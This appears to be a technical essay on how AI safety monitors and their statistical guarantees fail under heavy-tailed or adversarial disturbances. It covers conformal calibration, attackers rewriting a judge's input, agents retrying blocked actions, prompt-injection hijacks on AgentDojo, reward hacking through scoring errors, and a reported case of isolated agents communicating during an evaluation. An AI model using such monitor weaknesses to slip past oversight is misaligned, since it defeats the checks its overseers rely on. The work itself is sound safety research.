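Deployment simulation counts failures without extrapolating, so with N samples it can't measure failure rates below about 1/N. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and regards the method as a complement to red-teaming. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

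### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's scores on common inputs contain little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

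In the password game, training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 afterwards. Directly training the model not to reveal passwords reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did about as well.

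This training could hide failures that the score doesn't measure. It can also make measured failures more common, since a model that always reveals the password is perfectly predictable. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by following only the parts of the training signal that would lower an input's risk score.

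That safeguard can't protect anything outside the score. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the score measured only whether the reply began with an offensive word. Forecasts improved greatly, but the trained models they examined no longer gave usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour applied to a different token, so it didn't detect the collapse. They don't count these runs as successes. They later moved the penalty to the right token and used a gentler form of training. The models then answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared forecast error still fell by a factor of 3.2.

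The password score has a similar gap, because it covers only the first token of a reply. A model could get a better score by revealing the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it.

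This is reassuring about the most obvious way to evade the score. A developer who trains on a risk score should always keep some measurements out of training, as Schwarzer and Niekum recommend. But those measurements only detect failures common enough to appear in them. Even if all 8,064 replies had been independent, a run without leaks would rule out only leak rates above about 0.04%, and the forecast was meant for much rarer failures. The check also searched for the password itself, so it would have missed an encoded or translated version.

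## One monitor under every guarantee

Suppose a disturbance Z lowers a dangerous action's score by a random number of points, so the monitor misses the action when Z exceeds the margin m. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so the margin can be as wide as the designer likes. The disturbances are independent and nobody chooses them. (If an opponent picked Z, the probabilities below would not apply.)

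Z follows one of two laws:

light: P(Z > x) = e^(−x)

heavy: P(Z > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3)

The area under each curve is 1, so both laws have a mean of 1. For large x the heavy curve is approximately 8/x³, which gives the heavy law a tail index of 3. This law is a generalized Pareto distribution and differs only in scale from the heavy-tailed law in Deo's numerical illustrations. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives the formulas for this family. A fraction β of heavy disturbances exceed the level v = 2(β^(−1/3) − 1), and the tail average is 1 + 1.5v. Under the light law, v is ln(1/β) and the tail average is v + 1.

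| Fraction β | Level exceeded, light | Level exceeded, heavy | Tail average, light | Tail average, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.30 | 4.46 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 11.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 18 | 7.9 | 28 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 198 | 14.8 | 298 |

The typical heavy disturbance is smaller than the typical light one, and about a tenth of disturbances exceed 2.3 under either law. The difference is easy to miss in a small sample. Anthropic's test had 52 real overeager actions, and in that many draws from the heavy law, there is a 55% chance that none exceeds 6.9. A thousand draws would be enough to tell the laws apart, because about 11 would exceed 6.9 under the heavy law and only about one under the light law. But the team has to record Z itself, which requires knowing what each dangerous action would have scored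 without the disturbance.

### A bounded set taken from a model

A designer who assumes the light law might choose the set of all disturbances from 0 to 13.8 and give the monitor a margin of 13.8. The proof is correct under both laws, but disturbances fall outside the set about once in a million cases under the light law and about 2,020 times in a million under the heavy law. Over 10,000 dangerous actions, the designer expects 0.01 misses but will get about 20 if the heavy law holds.

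A physical limit that kept Z below 13.8 would prevent all of these misses.

Improving the monitor helps much less under the heavy law. If the designer halves every disturbance and keeps the margin at 13.8, the light law's miss rate falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, while the heavy law's falls only to about one in 3,250. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly point out that if safety training lowers all of a model's risk scores by the same factor, the shape of the tail doesn't change, so a forecast of the worst case may still be too low.

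### A bounded set taken from data

Another designer records 1,000 disturbances and sets the margin at the largest. If recorded and future disturbances follow the same distribution, a new one exceeds this margin with probability 1/1,001, whatever that distribution is.

The margin depends strongly on the law. The largest value has a median of 7.3 under the light law and 20.6 under the heavy one. In 80% of samples, it is between 6.1 and 9.2 under the light law and between 13.2 and 40.3 under the heavy one.

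The misses also differ in size. The mean overshoot past a margin m is always 1 under the light law. Under the heavy law it is 1 + m/2, a linear function of m like those that Ghosh and Resnick study, so it is 11.3 at the median margin of 20.6. The average over all heavy-law misses is lower, at 9.0, because monitors that happen to get a narrow margin miss more often and by less. This average equals the mean gap between the two largest of 1,001 draws. Belzile and Davison (2026) give the distribution of such gaps in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*.

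### A chance constraint

For a target of one miss in 1,000, the monitor needs a margin of 6.9 under the light law and 18 under the heavy law. For one miss in a million, it needs 13.8 and 198, respectively. Making misses 1,000 times rarer doubles the required margin under the light law and multiplies it by 11 under the heavy law.

If the designer assumes the light law but the heavy law holds, the margin of 6.9 gives one miss in 88 instead of one in 1,000. If the designer assumes the heavy law but the light law holds, the margin of 18 is safe, with one miss in 66 million, but the monitor blocks many harmless actions for no benefit.

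A margin of 198 may also be unattainable. If the widest tolerable margin is 20 points, the lowest possible miss rate under the heavy law is one in 1,331. A designer who knows the law will at least discover this before deployment and can look for another safeguard.

A designer who has only 1,000 draws and doesn't know the distribution may not discover that a margin is too small. Suppose the target is one miss in a million and the designer accepts any margin that none of the draws exceeds. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a margin of 30 passes this test in 78% of samples, although it allows 244 misses in a million. This is the 1/N barrier from Deo and Murthy's experiment.

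### What 1,000 examples can certify

With 1,000 labelled dangerous actions and a 1% target, conformal calibration sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, which gives an average miss rate of 10/1,001 under either law. The typical margin is about 4.6 under the light law and 7.3 under the heavy one.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) studies how the miss rate for a single set of examples varies around that average. If the draws are independent and the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, the miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Here k is 10, and the miss rate has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. Using the fifth-lowest score as the threshold reduces that chance to about 3%.

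*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) presents two kinds of control. One limits the average miss rate, and the other keeps the miss rate within a limit with a chosen confidence. In tests on solutions to mathematics problems, the monitors kept misses within the limit, but setting a low limit caused many false alarms.

| Target miss rate | What 1,000 examples support |
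|---|---|
| 1% on average | Yes, with the tenth-lowest score |
| 1% with 95% confidence | Yes, with the fifth-lowest score |
| 0.1% on average | Yes, with the lowest score |
| 0.1% with 95% confidence | No; the lowest score supports only 0.3% |
| One in a million on average | No; this takes 999,999 examples |

If the team calibrates under the light law and the disturbances then start to follow the heavy law, exchangeability fails. The miss rate of a monitor with a 1% target and a margin of 4.6 rises to 2.8%. With a 0.1% target, the typical margin is 7.3 and the miss rate rises to about 1%. The change multiplies the miss rate by about 3 at the 1% target and by about 10 at the 0.1% target.

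### A Wasserstein ball around the wrong law

Suppose the designer wants to bound the tail average at β = 0.001 for every distribution within a p-Wasserstein distance of 0.1 points from a central one. The worst tail average among these distributions exceeds the central distribution's by 0.1/β^(1/p). This formula comes from Deo's paper, and Kuhn and colleagues prove it for any loss that is linear in the disturbances.

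| Order of the ball | Increase | Worst tail average, light centre | Worst tail average, heavy centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ball | 0 | 7.9 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 107.9 | 128 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 31.2 |
| Infinite | 0.1 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

Now suppose the ball is centred on the light law and the true law is the heavy one. The distance of order 1 between them is the area between their tail curves, which cross at about x = 2.29. The light curve is higher before the crossing and lower after it. Because the two laws have equal means, the areas between the curves on either side of the crossing are equal, at 0.116 each. The distance is therefore 0.232, so the heavy law lies outside the ball.

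For order 2, the best pairing matches the largest light disturbance with the largest heavy one, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. The mean squares of the two laws are 2 and 4, and the mean product under this pairing is 2.5, so the squared distance is

2 + 4 − 2 × 2.5 = 1.

The distance of order 2 is exactly 1, ten times the radius. For order 3 and above it is infinite, because the heavy law has no finite third moment.

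At β = 0.001, the order-1 ball still protects against the heavy law, since its bound of 107.9 is far above the true tail average of 28. The order-2 and infinite-order bounds, 11.1 and 8.0, are below that average, so those balls do not protect against it. A monitor with a margin of 11.1 would miss about one dangerous action in 280.

The order-1 ball succeeds here because its bounds on rare events are extremely conservative. For the worst tenth of cases, its bound of 4.30 is slightly below the true tail average of 4.46, so the guarantee fails. The bound is too low for every β between about 4% and 22%. For the expected overshoot per case, the ball's bound is e^(−m) + 0.1 and the true value is (1 + m/2)^(−2). This bound holds except for margins between about 1.4 and 3.6, where it is too low by at most 0.016. The designer can't tell which of the ball's bounds will hold without knowing how the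 true law differs from the centre.

The comparison between orders changes when each ball is enlarged until it just contains the heavy law. The order-1 ball then needs a radius of 0.232, and its bound at β = 0.001 is 240. The order-2 ball needs a radius of 1, but its bound is 39.5, much closer to the true value of 28, because the order-2 distance gives more weight to long moves.

If the team instead centres the ball on a log of N draws, the average gap at any x between the log's tail curve and the true curve S is at most √(S(1 − S)/N). Integrating this bound over x for 1,000 draws gives an average order-1 distance of at most 0.05 under the light law and 0.12 under the heavy one. A radius of 0.1 is therefore comfortably large for the light law but may be too small for the heavy one.

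### Getting the tail index wrong

Suppose the heavy law is true and the designer knows that one disturbance in 100 exceeds 7.3. Beyond that level, the disturbances follow another generalized Pareto distribution with the same index of 3 and a scale of 9.3. If the designer has the right scale but uses an index of γ, the margin for one miss in a million is

7.3 + 9.3 × (10,000^(1/γ) − 1).

| Assumed tail beyond 7.3 | Margin | Actual misses per million |
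|---|---|---|
| γ = 2.5 | 368 | 0.16 |
| γ = 3 (correct) | 198 | 1 |
| γ = 4 | 91 | 10 |
| Exponential | 27 | about 320 |

The last row comes from drawing a straight line through the 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 levels on a logarithmic plot. In the opposite case, where the light law is true and the designer fits a power law through its 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 levels, the margin comes out at 74 instead of 13.8. Choosing the wrong kind of tail causes a larger error here than choosing a somewhat wrong index.

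Errors of this size in the index are ordinary. About ten of 1,000 draws exceed the 1-in-100 level, and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues also uses ten top scores. With ten exceedances, Charpentier and Flachaire's formula for the standard error of Hill's estimator, a common estimate of the index, gives 3/√10, or 0.95. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026), a paper on financial risk, notes that extrapolation magnifies such errors in proportion to the logarithm of the distance covered, measured in probability. Extrapolating from one in 100 to one in a million therefore turns an error in 1/γ into an error ln(10,000), or 9.2, times as large in the logarithm of the margin.

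Hill's estimator reaches even this precision only by assuming a pure power law. Extrapolating under the same assumption multiplies the 1-in-100 level, 7.3, by 10,000^(1/γ). Even with the correct index, γ = 3, this gives a margin of 157 instead of 198. The monitor misses twice as often as intended because the distribution is not yet close enough to a pure power law at 7.3.

Estimating the scale as well removes that bias but makes the index much less certain. With ten exceedances, Belzile and Davison's large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.42 for 1/γ, whose true value is 0.33, so the data can't rule out even an exponential tail. With 1,000 exceedances the standard error would be 0.04, but collecting them would take about 100,000 recorded disturbances.

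In a real fit, errors in the scale and the index can partly cancel. In Belzile and Davison's example of summer rainfall in Padua, the estimated index varied considerably with the chosen threshold, but the estimated 100-year level stayed almost constant. The table holds the scale fixed, so its margins show only the effect of the index.

### When the size of the overshoot matters

If every miss deletes the same database, the expected damage depends only on the miss rate. In that case, with a margin of 13.8, replacing the light-tailed law with the heavy-tailed one makes the expected damage about 2,020 times as large.

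If the monitor limits spending, the damage may grow with the overshoot. If each point beyond the margin lets through another $1,000, the expected loss per dangerous action is a tenth of a cent under the light law and $16 under the heavy law, about 16,000 times as much. The extra factor of 8 arises because misses overshoot further under the heavy law. If damage grows with the square of the overshoot, the expected damage is about 250,000 times as large under the heavy law as under the light law. If it grows with the cube, the expected damage under the heavy law is infinite.

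Capping the loss limits this effect. If the account declines anything beyond $5,000 per action, the expected loss under the heavy-tailed distribution falls from $16 to $6.80, though the miss rate stays the same.

### How each guarantee fails

A miss raises no alarm, so a team will notice a broken assumption only if it records disturbances, labels new dangerous actions or discovers the damage. In the table, the assumption fails either because the designer assumed the light law when the heavy one was true, or because the law changes from light to heavy after calibration. The exception is the last row, where the law is heavy throughout and the error is in the index.

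| Guarantee | Assumption | Result if true | Result if false | Is the failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded set, margin 13.8 | Z never exceeds 13.8 | No misses | About 2,020 misses per million | Usually: 87% of logs of 1,000 disturbances contain one above 13.8 |
| Largest of 1,000 disturbances | The log and deployment follow the same law | One miss in 1,001 on average | Typically about one in 100 | Not in the old log |
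| Chance constraint, margin 6.9 | The light law | One miss in 1,000 | One in 88 | Usually: a log of 1,000 has about 11 disturbances above 6.9 instead of one |
| Conformal calibration, 1% target | Exchangeability | At most 1% missed on average | About 2.8% missed | Only with newly labelled dangerous actions |
| Order-1 ball, radius 0.1, light centre | The true law is within 0.1 | Tail average at most 107.9 at β = 0.001 | True value is 28, so the bound holds; at β = 0.1 it narrowly fails | Probably, in a log of 1,000 |
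| Order-2 ball, radius 0.1, light centre | The true law is within 0.1 | Tail average at most 11.1 at β = 0.001 | True value is 28 | Probably, in a log of 1,000 |
| Extrapolation to one in a million | The fitted scale and index are correct | One miss per million | Ten per million if the index is 3 and the estimate is 4 | Hardly: one miss per 100,000 dangerous actions |

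## Whether failures come from chance or from an opponent

The miss rates in the worked example assume that nobody chooses the disturbance. If someone can produce many versions of a dangerous action, see which ones the monitor lets through and use one of those, a miss rate of one in 1,000 determines only how many versions they are likely to need. If the monitor misses each version independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 63% with 1,000 versions and 99% with 5,000.

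This kind of selection can happen without malice. Software that drafts 100 plans and carries out the one with the lowest danger score also tends to select for the monitor's errors, and so does a developer who trains an agent until it stops setting off alarms. People who rely on failure rates and people who rely on bounded sets disagree mainly about how often this happens in real deployments.

### The case for bounded sets, and the reply

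A proof about U holds even if an opponent picks the worst disturbance in U. A chance constraint doesn't protect against such an opponent, because it allows a fraction α of cases to fail and the opponent can choose those cases. Most ambiguity sets don't help much either. For example, an order-1 Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 points covers an opponent who adds 0.1 points to every disturbance, but not one who adds 3 points every time.

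An opponent can choose inputs outside the uncertainty set U, where the guarantee doesn't apply. If an edit-budget certificate covers two changed tokens, an attacker can change three or rewrite the whole request. When disturbances arise by chance, covering a set that contains 99% of them keeps the failure rate to at most 1%, but an opponent who can reach the other 1% at will may succeed with every attack.

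Defenders of bounded sets can answer that designers should enforce the set instead of assuming it. Ray separates rules that a program can check exactly, such as a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, from rules that need a judge, such as a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. The program checks the actual transfer amount, so an attacker can't get around the cap by changing only the text shown to a judge.

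This is the best argument for bounded sets, but enforcement can fail too. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated during a security evaluation in July. Any guarantee that assumed isolation would not have applied.

### An attacker with a budget

Ray proves a bound for rules that need a judge, and this bound combines a failure rate with a bounded set. The attacker knows how the judge scores text and where the threshold is. At each step, the attacker may replace the text the judge sees with any text within distance ρ of it, for example by inserting up to ρ tokens. The proposed action and its effect stay the same.

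The robustness margin η is the largest amount by which such changes can raise the probability of missing a dangerous action. (A monitor's own margin m is better when it is larger, but a larger η is worse.) Since η depends on the threshold, and calibration picks the threshold from a random sample, the theorem uses η̄, the largest value of η over all thresholds. If the team calibrates on examples without attacks to a miss rate of δ/H, then over a run of H steps,

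P(at least one miss) ≤ δ + H·η̄.

The proof sums over the steps as it does without an attacker, but each step now contributes at most δ/H + η̄. Dangerous actions in deployment must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples, apart from the attacker's changes.

With H = 50 and δ = 5%, a robustness margin of 0.1% doubles the bound to 10%. A margin of 2% raises it above 100%, which makes it useless. The true risk can also be high with a 2% margin. If all 50 actions are dangerous and the monitor independently misses each with probability 2.1%, the chance of at least one miss is 65%.

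The team can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η̄. If η̄ is 0.04% in this example, the target falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and the minimum number of dangerous examples rises from 999 to 1,666. If η̄ is 0.1% or more, no positive target remains and the filter has to block everything.

The stricter target works only if η̄ is a proven upper limit. Testing attacks can't prove one, because the best attack found so far gives only a lower limit on η̄. An edit-budget certificate can help because, at a fixed threshold, η is at most the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches but cannot certify. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 dangerous examples, all either certified or missed even without an attack.

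Taking the maximum over all thresholds can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose disturbances follow the light or heavy law of the worked example, and an attacker can lower any score by up to 3 more points. A monitor calibrated to one miss in 1,000 has a margin of 6.9 under the light law, and the attack raises its miss rate to 2%. Under the heavy law the margin is 18, and the miss rate rises only to 0.16%. But if the threshold leaves a margin of 3, the same attack raises the miss rate under the light law from 5% to 100%, so η̄ is 95%.

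A simpler remedy is to subtract 3 points from every calibration score before choosing the threshold. If no attack can lower a score by more than 3 points, an attacked action never scores lower than it would with 3 points subtracted, so the conformal bound also holds during the attack. The drawbacks are that this adds 3 points of margin and that the team still needs to prove the limit on attacks.

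Ray also tested one fixed rewrite of the judge's input. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewrite raised the miss rate on 35 dangerous instructions by 0.20 to 0.60 for 8 of 11 AI judges. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate, for instance, rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. These numbers apply to one threshold and one rewrite, so they don't show how a calibrated filter would perform. But a robustness margin of even 0.20 would make the bound useless for any run of five steps or more.

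An attacker may be able to give a dangerous action any score that harmless actions receive. A threshold strict enough to catch every dangerous action would then block every harmless one too.

### When blocking changes what the agent does

A filter also affects which actions it receives later, because an agent may reword a blocked action and try again. If the filter misses each new version with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that one gets through within 14 versions is 51%. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the filter and has no bad intent.

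Ray proves that data collected without a filter can't reveal this effect. For example, two agents might each propose up to two actions, with the judge giving every action the same score. Each agent's first action is dangerous with probability 20%. If it goes through, the second is always harmless, so the two agents produce identical logs when no filter is running. But after a block, agent A's next action is harmless, while agent B's is dangerous half the time.

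To rule out a miss, the filter must block each agent's first action, so it blocks an average of 0.8 harmless actions per run. It can then let A continue, but it must also block B's second action, which raises the average for B to 1.3. No one could distinguish these cases by analyzing the unfiltered logs.

In a test on AgentDojo, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes, each containing an attempt to hijack it. Without a filter, 45 attacks succeeded. A filter based on a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A filter based on a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls but let 30 attacks succeed, which was not a statistically significant reduction from 45.

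A second experiment ran 389 of these cases both with and without each filter. With the lighter filter, 29 attacks succeeded only when the filter was off, and 22 succeeded only when it was on. With the stricter filter, the numbers were 34 and 5. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Some may be noise, because the number of successful attacks without a filter fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments. Either way, counting the attacks that a filter would have blocked in an old log can overstate the filter's benefit.

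Feedback also affects which filter is best. In a two-step model that Ray solved exactly, a blocked agent tries again, and the second attempt is much more likely to be dangerous if the first had a high danger score. With the risk per run limited to 5%, a filter that also uses the first score when judging the second attempt blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average. The best filter that uses only the step number and the current score blocks 0.86, and the best single threshold blocks 1.14.

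A designer can limit retries directly, for instance by ending the run or calling a person after the first block. This makes false blocks more disruptive, but it prevents a persistent agent from turning a small miss rate into near-certain success.

### Training against an imperfect score

Training optimizes a score much harder than a few retries do. Kwa and colleagues write a language model's reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of a reply and X is the error in the reward. As in ordinary training from human feedback, the developer maximizes the average of U minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

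If a best model exists, it multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). When X and V are independent, this factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), and the average usefulness is

E[V·e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)],

just as it would be without any error. If V follows a standard normal distribution, this equals 1/β, so the model becomes more useful without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. The calculation requires E[e^(X/β)] to be finite. That is always true for a normal error, but for an exponential one with rate λ it is true only while β is above 1/λ.

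For a heavy-tailed error, the expectation is infinite for every β, and the reward can grow through errors alone. Suppose the error X satisfies P(X > t) = t^(−3). If training makes errors above 100 million appear in one reply in 10,000, the average reward rises by about 15,000 while average usefulness stays the same, and the divergence is only 0.0045.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a developer who keeps only replies with a reward above some level t. In the example below, 10% of replies are useful and earn 2 points, the rest earn nothing, and each reply's reward also includes an independent error. The error is either normal with a standard deviation of 1, or follows the light-tailed or heavy-tailed distribution from the worked example.

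| Keep replies with a reward above | Useful share, normal error | Useful share, exponential error | Useful share, power-law error, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 45% | 16% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 45% | 10.5% |

Under the power law, an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 98, so a very high reward is little evidence of whether the reply is useful. The general theorem for heavy-tailed errors requires the error X and the usefulness V to be independent, and V to have a much lighter tail than X. Under those conditions, the average usefulness of the selected replies returns to that of the original model as the reward threshold t rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness rises without limit instead.

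*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same three-way pattern for best-of-N selection, in which software generates N replies and returns the one with the highest score. The proof assumes that true usefulness is bounded and independent of the scoring error. As N grows, the true usefulness of the returned reply keeps improving if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they have exponential tails, and eventually falls back to the average if they have power-law tails.

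### When light tails are not enough

The independence assumption matters as much as the tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which usefulness follows a standard normal distribution. Replies with usefulness between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with variance 4, and other replies get none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of usefulness. But nearly all the extremely high rewards go to mediocre replies, because only those replies have errors, so the average usefulness of the selected replies falls to zero as t rises.

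Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a similar effect when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

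N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 point and the standard deviations by 0.3 points, N is about 260. A designer who checks only whether the scores have light tails would miss this problem, and one who checks average ranking accuracy could miss it too. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the score ranked 83% of reply pairs correctly, but selection still failed at large N.

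Limiting the score to a fixed range keeps reward from growing without bound, but it doesn't make errors independent of usefulness. The heavy-tail theorem therefore doesn't apply to a danger score between 0 and 1, but plans that fool the monitor can still outnumber safe ones among the lowest scores. Limiting the range can also create new errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

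### What reward models' tails look like

The measurements by Kwa and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. The two reward models they studied were already modest in size in 2024. Rewards for replies written by a language model looked approximately normally distributed. When they searched for high-reward token sequences, they found only extremely improbable ones with small gains in reward. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of about 13.

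*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics competition problems. In nine further examples chosen to test the assumption, the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. A good fit across the top 20% is weak evidence that the curve also describes one-in-a-million scores.

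Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a language model to find token sequences that the same Skywork model overrates. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than normal. The Skywork reward kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

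These results suggest that a tail measured on ordinary replies may not hold after optimization. They don't establish a power law, since Zhang and colleagues compared the tail with a normal distribution and used a reward model to measure true quality. In the same test, the two scores kept moving together under penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in a reply's probability more heavily. The paper's theorem for this penalty covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, but not power laws.

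In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the rewards separately for each of 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. But their rewards cannot exceed 1, and they call a tail heavy when many replies score close to that maximum, so their results don't show that any reward model has power-law errors.

Evidence on how often selection backfires is mixed. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 replies per prompt, and found that tail failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. Hsu and colleagues used up to 1,024 replies and often saw accuracy fall when the number of replies was large, including on school mathematics. The results may differ because 32 replies are too few to reach the part of the tail where scores become misleading, though the studies also used different models.

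### Evidence for one regime or the other

The most useful evidence is often about access to the monitor. If nobody who benefits from a miss can influence the inputs, and nothing in training or selection uses the monitor's score, the measured failure rate describes the risk reasonably well. If an outsider can submit text and see whether it got past the monitor, the rate is unreliable even if the log contains no attacks, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

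Past misses can also show whether something is reacting to the monitor. An opponent who sees alarms has little reason to lower a score much further than necessary, so misses may cluster just below the threshold τ. The team can lower τ and check whether the cluster moves down with it, which would be unlikely if the misses came from chance. Another sign of a reaction is a miss rate that falls after an update to the monitor and then climbs back while the mix of tasks stays the same.

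Measuring feedback from blocking requires an experiment. Ray recommends running the same tasks with and without the filter, and stating whether the agent can see when it has been blocked. Repeating the unfiltered runs would show how much of the difference is noise. Ray also wants developers to report where their calibration examples came from and what robustness margin they assume.

For selection by score, Gui and colleagues propose checking the top-ranked replies. Their statistic is the average true quality of these replies minus the average quality of all replies. A negative value means that the top-ranked replies are worse, on average, than replies chosen at random. The researchers use half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to check that the limit helps. The statistic was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help.

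A team can apply the same idea to a monitor by labelling a sample of the actions it scores as least dangerous. If dangerous actions are more common in that sample than among actions in general, choosing the plan with the lowest danger score makes failures more likely. Plotting the logarithm of the tail probability for scores of bad replies can help identify the type of tail. The curve bends downward for a normal tail, approaches a straight line for an exponential tail and flattens out for a power law.

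Neither check can justify a search much larger than the sample. If the score is misleading only in its top 0.01%, selecting from 64 replies changes the chance of a good result by at most 0.64 percentage points, but selecting from 10,000 could change it by up to 63 points. Gui and colleagues also simulated errors with a tail index of 30. Quality was still rising at 512 replies, although their theorem shows that it must eventually fall back to the average.

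## Whether a conditional guarantee is worth having

Even when nobody is attacking the monitor, people disagree about how much a guarantee adds if its assumption may be false. Critics think the worst outcomes lie outside the uncertainty set, so a proof that leaves them out achieves little. Defenders reply that preventing the failures inside the set is still worthwhile, and that people can check an assumption once it is stated. The guarantee's value depends largely on how much damage failures outside the set can cause.

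### An insurer that prevents the wrong fires

In one argument for the critics' side, a hypothetical fire insurer has revenue of $2.5 million a month. Every claim is finite, but claim sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 1 or less, so the mean claim is infinite and the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity.

The insurer then investigates every big fire and finds a way to prevent others of that kind. Within a few decades it has eliminated the kinds of fire that used to occur every year or every decade, which made up 95% of all fires. Its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the rare, enormous fires that made its expected loss infinite can still happen. It may even be worse off, since the smaller fires had served as warnings.

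A guarantee that covers only disturbances inside a bounded set doesn't change the expected damage if the damage from disturbances outside the set has an infinite mean. The expected damage is infinite with or without the guarantee.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the tail index. In the example, a $5 million fire happens roughly once a year and a $25 million fire roughly once a decade. If a fire five times as large is ten times as rare, the index is ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4, and the mean loss is finite. Insurers also care about survival as well as expected profit, and one that avoids the yearly fires can build up reserves and will probably survive longer.

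The most direct objection is that losses have a limit. An insurer never has to pay more than the sum of its policy limits, even if every claim so far fits a power law. The argument's proponent accepts this for most risks, except catastrophes that threaten humanity.

### What a cap changes

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with smallest loss x₀, except that no loss can exceed a cap T. The expected loss per incident is then

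x₀ + ∫ (x₀/x)^γ dx, with the integral running from x₀ to T.

Preventing the smallest 95% of losses leaves only those above v = 20^(1/γ)·x₀. If v is below T, they contribute

0.05v + ∫ (x₀/x)^γ dx, with the integral running from v to T.

If v is above T, all the remaining losses equal T and contribute 0.05T.

| Tail index | Share of expected loss removed, cap 10x₀ | Cap 1,000x₀ | Cap 1,000,000x₀ | No cap |
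|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3 | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| γ = 1.5 | 80% | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| γ = 1 | 85% | 38% | 20% | infinite before and after |
| γ = 0.5 | 91% | 31% | 1% | infinite before and after |

With a cap of 10x₀, losses are similar enough in size that removing 95% of incidents removes most of the expected loss for any of these tails. With a high cap, the share removed depends on the index. For γ = 1, prevention saves about 3x₀ per incident once the cap is above 20x₀. Raising the cap further increases the total loss but not the saving.

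So the insurer argument also holds for finite losses. When γ is 0.5 and losses are capped at a million times the smallest one, prevention is still nearly worthless. But the argument assumes that prevention misses the largest losses. A safeguard that stopped 95% of incidents of every size would remove 95% of the expected loss whenever the mean is finite. A bounded set usually leaves out the largest disturbances, so a designer who relies on one has good reason to cap the damage as well.

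### Many unrelated corner cases

The proponent's reply to the objection about caps is that most long-tail problems come from many rare, unrelated failures, each with limited damage, rather than from a single enormous event. A self-driving car with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion different groups of six that might interact badly, and fixing one bad interaction doesn't fix the others.

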